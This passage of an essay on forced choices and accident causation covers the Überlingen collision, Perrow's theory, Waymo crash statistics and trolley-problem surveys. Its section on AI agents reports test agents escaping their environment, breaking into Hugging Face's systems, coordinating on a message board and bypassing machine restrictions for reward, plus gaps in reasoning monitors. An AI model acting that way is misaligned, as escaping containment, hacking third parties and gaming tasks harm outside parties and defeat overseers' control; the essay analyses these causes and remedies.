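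The BFU listed night staffing and incomplete, partly contradictory TCAS rules among the systemic causes. The manual that prohibited the Tupolev's crew from manoeuvring against TCAS also described air traffic control as the basic system for avoiding collisions. The US Federal Aviation Administration's case study, *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, reports the investigators' conclusion that each crew followed its own training and that the difference in training led to the accident.

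The aircraft collided at 34,890 ft. The controller had not told the Boeing to descend, so if both crews had followed only the controller, the Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 ft and the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 ft below. If both had obeyed TCAS, one would have climbed while the other descended. Either rule would probably have kept them apart that night if both crews had followed it.

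Three months after the accident, the BFU recommended that pilots follow TCAS whatever the controller says, unless doing so would be too dangerous. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) amended its procedures along these lines in 2003. Giving TCAS precedence made sense because it issues instructions only when normal separation has already failed, and it coordinates the two aircraft, whereas a controller may not know what instructions either crew has received from TCAS.

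Designers also changed the warning logic. TCAS could already reverse an order during an encounter, but it did not at Überlingen, where both aircraft were descending. Version 7.1, which European rules required on airliners by December 2015, is better at detecting that situation and reversing one of the orders.

Advocates of choice rules can fairly claim the precedence rule as one of theirs, because it determines what a crew should do once the conflict exists. It is also an upstream measure, since ICAO adopted it years before any particular crew needed it. The two orders conflicted because two sets of instructions disagreed, so putting one first leaves the crew with a harmless option, whereas obeying a rule about whether to hit a pedestrian or a cyclist still leaves someone injured.

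The rule has not eliminated the problem. The Swiss Accident Investigation Board's *Final Report no. 2165* concerns an airliner and a business jet that nearly collided over Switzerland in June 2011. According to a summary that Squawk7777 (2013) reposted on a pilots' forum, one crew followed TCAS at first, then went back to the controller's instructions. The aircraft came within 50 ft of each other vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally.

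### Tasks that AI agents could not solve

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Copies of the models were working as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own. Each had a task from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which models must find a hidden answer by a prescribed method. Many of the tasks could not be solved that way.

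An agent with such a task could report that it had failed or look for an answer outside its set limits. Stopping would have harmed nobody, so this was not a real forced choice. But the scoring made it look like one, because an honest report of failure presumably scored no higher than any other failure. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the problem as "difficult tasks without a safe exit" and calls it a key driver of the agents' behaviour.

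Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. The company's main evidence is that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on an improvised message board during the incident. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. OpenAI also found that the agents rarely gave up, and that those given more reasoning effort were more likely to join the board.

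Three outside researchers reached a similar conclusion after six days at OpenAI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had taken part in the attack. They attribute the agents' search for ways to cheat largely to the impossible tasks, which the benchmark's creators put at 30–40% of the total. OpenAI's figure is lower, at 22%, possibly because its grader accepted a right answer however an agent had obtained it. The agents did not know this, and many that already had the right answer kept working for days because they expected the grader to check their method, although the extra work could not raise their score.

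An impossible task was not enough to make an agent join in. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, so if it spread the tasks evenly, several thousand must have had one that no model had ever solved. Most of those agents never appeared on the board, and some that did refused to take part. One called the activity "clearly unethical" in its reasoning and wrote, "We won't." After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. When the model ran with the instructions and software of OpenAI's public products, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold. This suggests the instructions also mattered a great deal.

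OpenAI found other causes in training. One training task required an agent to publish a post with a particular update time, but the interface did not let it set one. The agent bypassed restrictions on its machine to change the time, and OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that the agent was rewarded for this. Such behaviour became more common during a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the attack. OpenAI had also trained its models to cooperate with other agents, and it believes they kept doing so when they were supposed to work alone. In one case, an agent hesitated over an action that its task did not permit, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO".

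The remaining causes concern supervision. OpenAI had programs that monitor a model's written reasoning, but it did not run them on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. One of its teams had noticed activity on an earlier message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand how important it was.

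OpenAI plans to reward models in training for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. It is also training them to distrust unauthorised instructions and to stay within their original permissions during long tasks. It blocked ExploitGym from running and now requires monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or evaluation. It expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

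Rewarding a model for stopping is hard because the grader may be unable to tell an impossible task from a difficult one. Suppose a solution earns 1 point and any report that a task is broken earns *r* points. An agent then scores higher on average by reporting a task as broken whenever its chance of solving it honestly is less than *r*. If *r* is 0.2, the agent should give up on every task it has less than a one in five chance of solving, which would spoil a test meant to find the limits of its ability. If *r* is zero, the agent has no incentive to stop. OpenAI's answer is to reward only correct reports, but that requires knowing which tasks are broken, and a task that nobody has solved may only be difficult.

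All the evidence about training comes from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues did not examine how the behaviour arose, and they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read the transcripts. OpenAI also set the period they studied and could redact non-public information. Neither investigation tested whether agents trained to stop would have stayed out of Hugging Face's systems. Experiments that add a reporting channel come closer to testing this.

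### Where the search for causes stops

OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first saw the break-in mainly as a security issue, and later understood that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. The two explanations are compatible, since stronger isolation might have contained agents that were still inclined to cheat, but they lead to different repairs. Researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) think that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents. METR, the evaluation group where two of the outside investigators work, wants investigations to examine whether misbehaviour goes back to particular training runs and whether the developer's remedies would address that cause, according to The Decoder.

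In *Human Error and the Problem of Causality in Analysis of Accidents* (1990), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen argued that investigators need a *stop rule* because every cause has earlier causes. In practice, he argued, they stop when they reach something familiar enough to count as an explanation, preferably with a known cure. Where they stop also depends on their purpose, because people looking for someone to blame will stop at a person who could have acted differently.

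In the Commerce case, the NTSB traced the accident only as far as the crews and the railroad's enforcement of its rules. It mentioned the missing derail but left it out of the probable cause, although Union Pacific then installed derails at all comparable sidings. An investigator working for the residents might also have asked why there were houses so close to the tracks.

A sceptic would say this makes the prevention claim too easy to support. If investigators can always keep searching, they will eventually find a decision that someone could have made differently, so any forced choice counts as preventable.

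Knowing the outcome makes such a decision look worse than it did at the time. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975) by having people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimate how likely each outcome had been. People who did not know the result gave a British victory a probability of about 34%, while those who had read that the British won gave it about 57%. Asking participants to answer as if they did not know the outcome did little to reduce the effect.

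Sidney Dekker, who studies human error in aviation and other industries, applies both points to accident reports in *The Field Guide to Understanding 'Human Error'* (2014). In his view, a root cause is just where investigators stopped looking. He recommends reconstructing why people's actions made sense to them at the time. The Tupolev's crew had been watching the other aircraft with some uncertainty when the controller clearly ordered them to descend, then repeated the order. As they saw it, the controller had a radar screen and had already chosen descent as the solution.

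Defenders of the upstream approach can reply that some causes were on record before the accident and were not invented in hindsight. Union Pacific already had the handbrake rule, and its supervisors knew crews were ignoring it. Managers in Zurich knew controllers worked alone. In January 2001, 17 months before Überlingen, two Japan Airlines aircraft nearly collided after one crew followed a controller's order to descend while TCAS was telling them to climb. In OpenAI's case, a team had seen the warning signs in May.

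The investigations may exaggerate how alarming the facts looked before the accidents. Controllers in Zurich had worked alone at night for years without such a collision, and crews at Montclair had previously left cars on their air brakes without an accident. Inspectors visiting either organisation beforehand would probably have found other bad practices, and they would have had no sure way to tell which would lead to a disaster.

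The stop rule is also less of a problem for an engineer than for a historian or a judge. To prevent the next accident, an engineer only needs to find a necessary condition that someone can remove at a reasonable cost, not the one true cause. Stopping at a cause with a known cure therefore makes sense if the cure is a good one. After the Commerce derailment, Union Pacific also reissued its instructions for securing cars. This was the familiar cure, but crews had already been ignoring such instructions, and a derail works even if they do.

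### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow made a more radical objection in *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the reactor accident at Three Mile Island. He argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both *interactively complex* and *tightly coupled*. In an interactively complex system, small failures can combine in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot understand at the time. In a tightly coupled system, one event follows another so quickly or rigidly that nobody can step in. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they result from how the system works, even if they are rare.

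The number of possible combinations supports him. A system with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. Most are harmless, but no team can examine them all, so a fault tree may leave out a dangerous one.

Perrow also argued that safety devices can make matters worse by adding complexity. Überlingen is a good example. Airlines had installed TCAS to prevent collisions when controllers fail, and it probably prevented many. But this upstream measure also created a new kind of forced choice, because a crew could now receive opposite orders from TCAS and the controller. The other conditions, such as the late airliner, the maintenance work and the sleeping colleague, were each fairly ordinary.

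Commerce fits Perrow's theory much less well. Perrow classed railways as tightly coupled but not complex, and the danger of heavy cars on a slope without brakes was easy to understand. OpenAI's description of its own incident as a "rare and unexpected confluence of events" resembles Perrow's account, but the company also reports that several of the contributing factors had been growing more common in training, so it could have discovered them separately.

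One reply to Perrow is that designers can interrupt a combination of failures without foreseeing it. A second controller on duty at Zurich would have helped whether the trouble came from a broken telephone, a late arrival or something nobody had thought of. Slowing down beside a parked van helps whether a pedestrian steps out, a dog runs out or a door opens. Measures that create extra time directly loosen the coupling, so Perrow's own theory supports adopting them.

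Other critics point to organisations that have run dangerous systems with few accidents. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin studied American air traffic control and aircraft carriers and credited their safety record to constant training, overlapping checks and the freedom of junior staff to stop an operation. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan tested both views against the history of American nuclear weapons and found enough near-disasters to think Perrow's pessimism fitted the evidence better.

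Even the Three Mile Island accident may have been foreseeable. In September 1977, 18 months earlier, a similar valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and misleading readings led the operators to cut back the emergency cooling too. That reactor was running at low power and suffered no serious damage. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins has cited such warnings to argue that Three Mile Island was largely a failure of management.

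Perrow's theory gives no rate for normal accidents, which makes it hard to test. A long period without such an accident is compatible with the theory, just as an accident with a removable cause is compatible with the prevention claim. Perrow also wanted society to act before a forced choice arises. He thought it should abandon systems such as nuclear power, where the worst accident is catastrophic and alternatives exist, and should tolerate and improve others, such as aviation. If nobody can exclude forced choices from a system, it may be better not to build it, or to keep it out of places where those choices would be deadly.

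### Frequency and cost

Case reports can show convincingly that someone could have removed a cause. Union Pacific installed the derails, so derails were feasible, and a working one at Montclair would very probably have kept the cars off the main line. The BFU is equally definite that the prescribed separation would have prevented the collision. The evidence against OpenAI's impossible tasks is weaker because it is mainly a correlation between unsolved tasks and the agents' behaviour.

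Such reports do not show how often forced choices occur. The NTSB's brief does not include a count of the freight cars that stood safely at Montclair without handbrakes, or of the runaways that rolled to a stop as the dispatchers had expected. The BFU's recommendations do not depend on how many crews have received conflicting orders and landed safely. Without these figures, readers cannot work out from the reports what fraction of careless acts lead to a forced choice, or what fraction of forced choices have a removable cause.

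The investigations do not show whether a remedy is worth its cost. The damage at Commerce came to an estimated $2.4 million. If a derail costs $50,000 to install and maintain (an invented figure), the same money would pay for 48 of them. On property damage alone, derails would break even if they prevented one such accident for every 48 installed, over the life of the equipment. A full calculation would also include the injuries prevented and the trains derailed by mistake. The BFU recommended having at least two controllers on duty in Zurich at all times, with others to cover approaches and breaks, but its recommendations did not include the cost of the extra staff.

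Investigation reports are also a skewed sample of forced choices. Investigators mostly write about events that ended badly, and both the NTSB and the BFU look for causes that someone can correct. A dispatcher who stops a few slow runaway cars by diverting them into an empty siding will probably never appear in a federal report.

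## How often vehicles are left without a good option

Researchers can avoid a sample made up of notable disasters by taking every fatal crash in one place over several years and asking how each would have gone with a different driver. Waymo, a driverless-taxi company, did this for Chandler, a city near Phoenix, Arizona, where its cars were already carrying passengers. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) started with all 107 fatal crashes there between 2008 and 2017 and could simulate 72. They excluded the others for reasons such as missing records, a speed limit above 45 mph, or vehicles that Waymo's software could not drive, such as motorcycles.

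### Replaying the Chandler crashes

An outside engineering firm, which did not know that Waymo would use the results, reconstructed the speeds and paths of the people involved. Waymo's researchers then replaced one human driver at a time with their software. If the software started from the same spot as a speeding human but kept to the speed limit, it would reach the junction later and might avoid the collision by luck. The researchers therefore timed its approach so that the two vehicles would collide if neither reacted, and they assumed that the other driver never reacted. They ran each case five times and kept the worst result.

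The study distinguishes the *initiator*, who made the first unexpected move, such as turning left across oncoming traffic, from the *responder*, who had to react to it.

| Role taken by the software | Simulations | Collision avoided | Collision less severe | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

An initiator creates the danger, so he can prevent the crash simply by driving differently beforehand. The software did so by stopping at red lights, staying in its lane and waiting for a gap in the traffic, and it never needed an emergency manoeuvre. This result was almost certain in advance, since no developer would knowingly release a car that runs red lights. It still supports the prevention claim, because it shows how many fatal crashes begin with a decision that a driver could easily have made differently.

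The responder role is a harder test, because someone else creates the danger and the responder can prevent the crash only by seeing it coming or reacting in time. The software avoided 32 collisions as the responder, 20 of them without steering sharply or braking harder than about 5 m/s². The other 12 required an emergency manoeuvre.

That leaves seven collisions. In three, another vehicle ran into the car from behind, once while the car was waiting at a red light. In the other four, a driver turned left across the car's path too late for it to avoid a crash. It still hit at a lower speed than the human driver had, 13 mph instead of 39 in the best case and 35 mph instead of 43 in the worst. Trent Victor, who co-wrote the study, had said while at Volvo that self-driving cars would never get into a dilemma. The seven cases show that other drivers can leave a car with no way to avoid a crash,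 though these cases are not necessarily dilemmas.

The sample favours the software in one respect. It includes only situations that a human driver handled badly, and none that humans handle well but the software might not. In November 2026 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Replaying old human crashes is a poor way to find such a fault. The numbers are also small. The software avoided all ten collisions in which it had to respond to a pedestrian, but a system that failed in a quarter of such cases would still avoid all ten collisions about 6% of the time.

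A more serious problem for counting dilemmas is that the simulations mostly left out other traffic, because the records seldom showed who else was on the road. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that they did not account for other vehicles blocking the view. In the parked-van case, both the van and the cyclist would probably have been missing. Some of the 12 emergency escapes might have been forced choices if a cyclist had been alongside or a lorry close behind. The study therefore estimates how often the car would still have crashed, 7 times in 39, but not how often it would have had to choose whom to hit.

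### The attentive driver

Some of the human drivers in Chandler may have been drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so doing better than they did is a modest achievement. Waymo also compares its software with a model that sets a higher standard than the average human driver. The modelled driver is "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict" (NIEON), meaning sober and already looking at the danger when it develops.

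Waymo ran this model through Chandler crashes in which the software was the responder. It treated these collisions as "potentially avoidable" unless another vehicle had hit the car from behind. The model starts with the position and speed the software had reached when the conflict began. If the model avoids a collision, an attentive human could therefore have avoided it from the same starting point. The comparison deliberately measures only the emergency response, so it does not assess whether a careful human would have been in that situation.

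The car passing the parked van at 50 km/h reacts in half a second and hits the pedestrian at 32 km/h. An attentive human driver at the same speed takes a full second to react and hits the pedestrian at about 48 km/h. But if the human had slowed to 30 km/h before reaching the van, he would have stopped with 1.7 m to spare, even with the slower reaction.

### The Santa Monica collision

On the morning of 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned left. It was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) past five vehicles queued at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and a large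 SUV. The Waymo braked but hit her near its right headlight, and she reported minor injuries.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) gave the impact speed as under 6 mph. According to its "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. The statement does not name the model, but the description fits NIEON. The comparison is plausible, because if both drivers braked at 7 m/s², the human would only have to start braking 0.3 seconds later than the car to account for the whole difference.

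Critics can accept that figure and still ask why the car was doing 17 mph. Five days after the collision, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given that it was close to a school at drop-off time (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). The document also mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. Kuipers' learner driver, who slows down in a narrow street just in case, would have had several reasons to slow down here.

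Waymo's figures suggest that the car would have avoided hitting the girl if it had been going slightly slower. Under steady braking, the square of the speed falls in proportion to the distance covered. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph reduces the square by 289 − 36 = 253. Stopping from 15 mph reduces it by only 225, so a car doing 15 mph that braked equally hard from the same point would have stopped before reaching her. By the same reasoning, a human driver approaching at 9 mph would have stopped in time even if he had started braking as late as Waymo's model did. The model slowed from 17 to 14 mph, which reduces the square by 93, and stopping from 9 mph reduces it by only 81. The girl was also almost across the car's path when it hit her, so she might have got clear if the car had arrived slightly later.

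The calculation assumes that she would have run out equally far ahead of a slower car. It also relies on hindsight, since another child might step out closer to the car, and 15 mph would then be too fast. In Waymo's favor, 17 mph was well below the 25 mph limit at that spot. However, driving 50 m at 15 mph instead of 17 takes less than a second longer, which is a small delay when passing a queue of cars outside a school.

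The 15 mph figure also comes up in a dispute over whether the car was speeding. The collision happened about 40 feet (12 m) past the end of a 15 mph zone. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argued that the car had therefore probably broken the limit moments earlier. The location doesn't show this, because the car had just turned a corner and may have been accelerating. It could have gone from 15 to 17 mph in that distance by accelerating at less than 1 m/s². NHTSA is examining whether the car obeyed the limits, and the NTSB's investigation was still open in September 2026.

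Neither agency mentions a second person whom the car would have hit by steering away, so a rule for choosing between victims would not have applied. The case resembles Tempe more than the trolley problem because the car's speed and its response to foreseeable pedestrians mattered more than any last-second choice. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports from federal records that this was the second time a Waymo had made contact with a child. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, which requires the whole fleet's record.

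### The road record

Waymo itself publishes the longest such record. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those expected of average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. Some of the counts below are calculated from its published percentages.

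| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| Cyclist injured | 9 | 65 | 86% |

Waymo's crash counts come from reports that federal rules require, and the company makes its data available for others to check. But the human crash rate is an estimate, and much of the dispute is about how Waymo calculates it. NHTSA estimates that drivers do not report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes falls from 82% to about 74%, which is still large.

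Comparisons between cities depend heavily on the local human benchmarks. Waymo's cars have similar injury crash rates in San Francisco and Phoenix, at 0.67 and 0.56 per million miles. The human rate Waymo uses is 6.71 in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, partly because Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. The larger reduction in San Francisco, 90% against 71% in Phoenix, therefore comes entirely from the benchmark. Weighting by district is reasonable in principle, since busy districts are more dangerous for everyone.

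Empty cars also complicate the comparison with human drivers. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half of their California miles without a passenger. An empty car has no occupants to injure, whereas a human-driven car always has at least one. This may make Waymo's overall injury figures look better, but it can't explain the reduction in injured pedestrians and cyclists, who are outside the car.

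The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, has independently compared driverless Waymos with human drivers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. On that basis, Waymos had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. The researchers acknowledge that this judgement is subjective, and they still had to use Waymo's own mileage figures because no federal rule requires companies to publish them.

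Their results also varied by city. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports reductions of 76% in Phoenix and only 35% in San Francisco, and a slightly higher rate than human drivers in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's injury figures instead show a larger reduction in San Francisco than in Phoenix. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they measure different kinds of crash, and Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the variation may reflect inconsistency in what counts as reportable. Both studies find a large overall reduction, and that agreement is more informative than either study's exact percentage.

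Teoh and colleagues also found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymos 40% less often than human-driven cars, which is evidence against the idea that careful driving causes many rear-end collisions. Waymos rear-ended the vehicle ahead 91% less often, so cautious driving evidently does less to prevent being hit from behind. In Waymo's more recent figures, rear-end collisions make up nearly half of all its injury crashes.

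Comparing the cars with average drivers shows whether replacing those drivers would reduce crashes, but not whether the cars are as careful as they could be. Streetsblog USA considers the human average far too low a standard. Waymo says it cannot easily compare its record with that of attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive attentively. The results also may not apply to other roads. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance, and Waymo's benchmarks exclude freeways.

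The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Waymo's category of serious injuries includes deaths, and it contains only three crashes. That count is consistent with a true average of about one to nine crashes over the same distance, so the reduction could be anywhere from 85% to 99%. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes of highly automated cars in the federal reports up to the end of 2024. Waymo drove 50 million miles in that period, according to CBT News. American drivers kill about 1.1 people per 100 million miles, so average human drivers would also have had a better than 50% chance of driving that far without a death. Streetsblog USA's *The False ‘Trolley Problem’ At the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* reports that Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, speaks of "when" its cars will be in a fatal crash, not "whether".

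### Dilemmas hidden in crash reports

None of these studies counted forced choices, but crash records give a rough upper limit on how often they end in injury. If every injury crash had been a forced choice, Waymo's cars would have faced one about every 1.5 million miles. If we count only the 24 crashes that injured a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist, the rate falls to one every 11 million miles. Most of these crashes probably weren't forced choices, so the true rate of forced choices that cause injury is likely to be lower. This supports the claim that forced choices are rare on any single trip, at least where Waymo operates. A hypothetical fleet that drove a billion miles a year could still have up to about 90 forced-choice crashes a year that injure pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists.

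The ceiling does not cover forced choices that ended without a crash. For example, a car may have to swerve towards a cyclist and narrowly miss him, leaving no crash to report. When there is a crash, the record may not show that the choice was forced. Teoh and colleagues explain that if a car brakes for a pedestrian and is hit from behind, they do not count the pedestrian as involved. That is sensible for counting pedestrian injuries, but if the car could only hit the pedestrian or brake in front of a tailgater, the dilemma appears in the statistics as an ordinary rear-end collision.

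To count dilemmas rather than infer their absence from crash reports, analysts would need to know which other paths the car could have taken and who was in them. Police records seldom include this, but driverless cars record much more of their surroundings. A company could take every emergency manoeuvre in its logs, simulate the alternatives, and count the cases in which each one would probably have caused serious harm. It could then rerun those cases from five or ten seconds earlier at a lower speed to see how many dilemmas no longer occur.

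## Thought experiments, surveys and the dilemmas that remain

A developer could know exactly how often forced choices occur and still not know what a car should do in one. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) argued that people need to agree beforehand on how to resolve such dilemmas, whether they are rare or extremely rare. They asked the public how to resolve them, to find out what people might agree on.

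### The Moral Machine

In June 2016 the researchers opened a website where visitors decided what a driverless car should do when it could not save everyone. In one scenario the car's brakes have suddenly failed. It will kill three elderly pedestrians if it stays on course, or its three passengers if it swerves. The visitor clicks on one of the two outcomes. A session had 13 scenarios, 12 of them drawn from about 26 million possibilities. The site collected 39.61 million decisions from more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

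*The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) lists the size of each preference, which is how much more often visitors spared one group than the other.

| Visitors preferred to spare | Lead in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 58 |
| More lives over fewer | 51 |
| The young over the old | 49 |
| Pedestrians crossing legally over jaywalkers | 35 |
| People of higher status over lower | 35 |
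| Fit people over less fit | 16 |
| Women over men | 12 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 10 |
| Whoever was safe if the car stayed on course | 6 |

Because visitors chose between only two outcomes, a lead of 49 points means that they spared the younger group about three times out of four. The strength of the preferences varied between countries. Visitors from a group of mainly Asian and Islamic countries gave much less weight to youth, and visitors from countries with greater economic inequality favoured high-status people more strongly.

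The scenarios leave out most of what makes real emergencies difficult. Every outcome is certain, and so are each person's age, fitness and social status, although no sensor can detect whether a pedestrian is an executive. Awad and colleagues said that assuming certainty was technologically unrealistic but kept the project manageable. They also acknowledged that their participants were self-selected.

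### When people have a third option

Visitors to the site could not say that a car should ignore age or sex. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) suspected that this restriction had produced some of the preferences visitors expressed. They gave 2,352 Americans and Britons the same kind of two-way choice, but also offered about half of them a third option, to treat the lives of both groups equally. In a second study, 843 Americans saw a reworded third option, under which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature being tested.

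| Question | Two options only | Chose "treat equally" | Chose the reworded option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children or elderly people | 96.1% save children | 77.3% | 61.1% |
| Women or men | 87.7% save women | 97.9% | 92.6% |
| More people or fewer | 99.6% save more | 39.7% | 17.9% |

The preference for women nearly disappeared, while most people still wanted to save the larger number. The preference for children fell in between and depended on the wording. Awad and colleagues pointed out in their reply that the first version of the third option was the only one that did not mention killing. They also had unpublished data from 585,531 visitors who could adjust a slider for each factor after their session, where the midpoint meant equal treatment. The strong preferences, including the one for the young, remained, but most visitors moved the social status slider to the middle.

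Paulo and colleagues suggest that the sliders may have understated the wish for equality, because each slider started at an estimate of the visitor's own preference and people do not like to contradict themselves. They also note that "equally" could mean ignoring personal traits or tossing a coin. With five people on one side and one on the other, a coin toss would kill three on average, and only 0.3% of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted to save the smaller group. Researchers now put similar questions to language models. Anyone who uses such answers as a specification, whether they come from people or models, has to know which options the question left out.

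People also answer differently when the outcomes are uncertain. In *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?*, Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues (2019) told participants that staying in the lane or swerving could each lead to a collision, with known or unknown likelihood. Across two experiments with 1,638 people, participants considered staying in the lane and making an emergency stop a reasonable default, even when it did not minimise the expected loss. Their judgements of that action also changed less after a bad outcome than their judgements of swerving. *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* reports experiments in which people were more willing to save the pedestrians at the driver's expense as the risk to the pedestrians rose.

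The public's default is therefore close to Davnall's rule of braking in a straight line. This makes the rule easier to introduce, but does not show that it is right. If people prefer braking even where swerving would do less harm on average, following that preference will lead to more deaths, and a developer who follows it should know how many.

### Four objections to trolley cases

Philosophers mostly use trolley cases for something other than surveys. In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Keeling (2019) defends this use against four objections.

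Critics object that such cases will never happen. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich has argued that a car going fast enough to face a dilemma will rarely have enough control to make a meaningful decision. The parked-van case counts against this argument, since the car there cannot stop but can still move about a metre sideways. Keeling grants that cars will never meet a trolley case, but he compares such cases to the ideal gas law, which describes real gases well although no gas is ideal. An imagined case similarly isolates one feature of an action so that we can see whether it makes a moral difference.

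Keeling's best illustration is a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A nearby car can brake, in which case the motorcyclist will slide into the pedestrians and kill them, or it can accelerate into him, killing him and saving them. Keeling thinks braking is permissible. If he is right, avoiding harm cannot be the only thing that matters, because then the car would have to deliberately hit the motorcyclist. Software that simply minimised expected deaths would hit him, and a reviewer could find that defect in the specification before any such accident happened.

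The comparison with gases is weaker than the example. Physicists trust the gas law because they have measured real gases and know at what pressures it becomes inaccurate. Nobody can check a moral judgement about a simplified case in the same way. Keeling has shown that an impossible case can be relevant, but not how far its lesson applies to real traffic.

The objection from uncertainty comes from Nyholm and Smids, who consider reasoning about risks categorically different from reasoning about known outcomes. Keeling answers with the standard model of decisions under risk. The car considers several possible worlds, such as one in which the pedestrian steps out and one in which she does not. For each action it multiplies the probability of each world by the moral value of the outcome there, and it picks the action with the highest sum:

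Σ *cr*(ωᵢ) × *u*(*x*ᵢ).

Here *cr* is the probability the car assigns to a world ω, and *u* is the value of the outcome *x*. Trolley cases help to determine *u*, which the car needs whether or not there is uncertainty about which world is real.

This reply works only if *u* already includes the moral importance of risk. In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2024) point out that a utilitarian prefers one certain death to two, but need not prefer a one in two chance of one death to a one in three chance of two deaths. The expected numbers of deaths are 0.5 and 0.67, but a utilitarian can use a different criterion. Fairness raises the same difficulty. Exposing 100 people to a 1% risk each and killing one chosen person both cause one death on average, yet most people would not consider them equivalent. Keeling defines outcomes broadly enough to include unfair exposure,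 but he cannot determine how much it should count from a case in which everything is certain.

Engineers also object that cars do not follow written moral rules. Keeling accepts this as a decisive objection to algorithms that take a list of potential victims and return a verdict. One such algorithm, by the philosopher Derek Leben, chooses the action that gives the person least likely to survive the best chance. To use it, a car would have to know how many people were involved and how likely each was to survive under each action. Keeling replies that an account of what makes actions right need not be a procedure for deciding what to do. Philosophers can tell engineers what matters, and engineers can take it into account when they design the system.

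Himmelreich's remaining objection is that people disagree about moral principles, so society needs a political compromise rather than the right answer to a puzzle. Keeling agrees that the rules need broad acceptance but denies that this is enough, because a majority could accept an immoral rule. The preference for sparing people of higher status in the Moral Machine survey is a plausible example. However, Keeling doesn't explain how to choose between moral arguments when careful people still disagree, as Thomson eventually did with her earlier self. A legislature can vote on such disagreements after a debate that thought experiments can at most improve.

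### Two programmers and one principle

Keeling did not say how to build the lessons into the software. In *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, Basl and Behrends (2020) think that both supporters and critics of trolley cases misunderstand this step. Supporters want to work out the right action in an imagined case and program the car to copy it. Critics reject the cases for leaving out risk and legal liability, but a trolley case can include risk, for example with a switch that works only 80% of the time.

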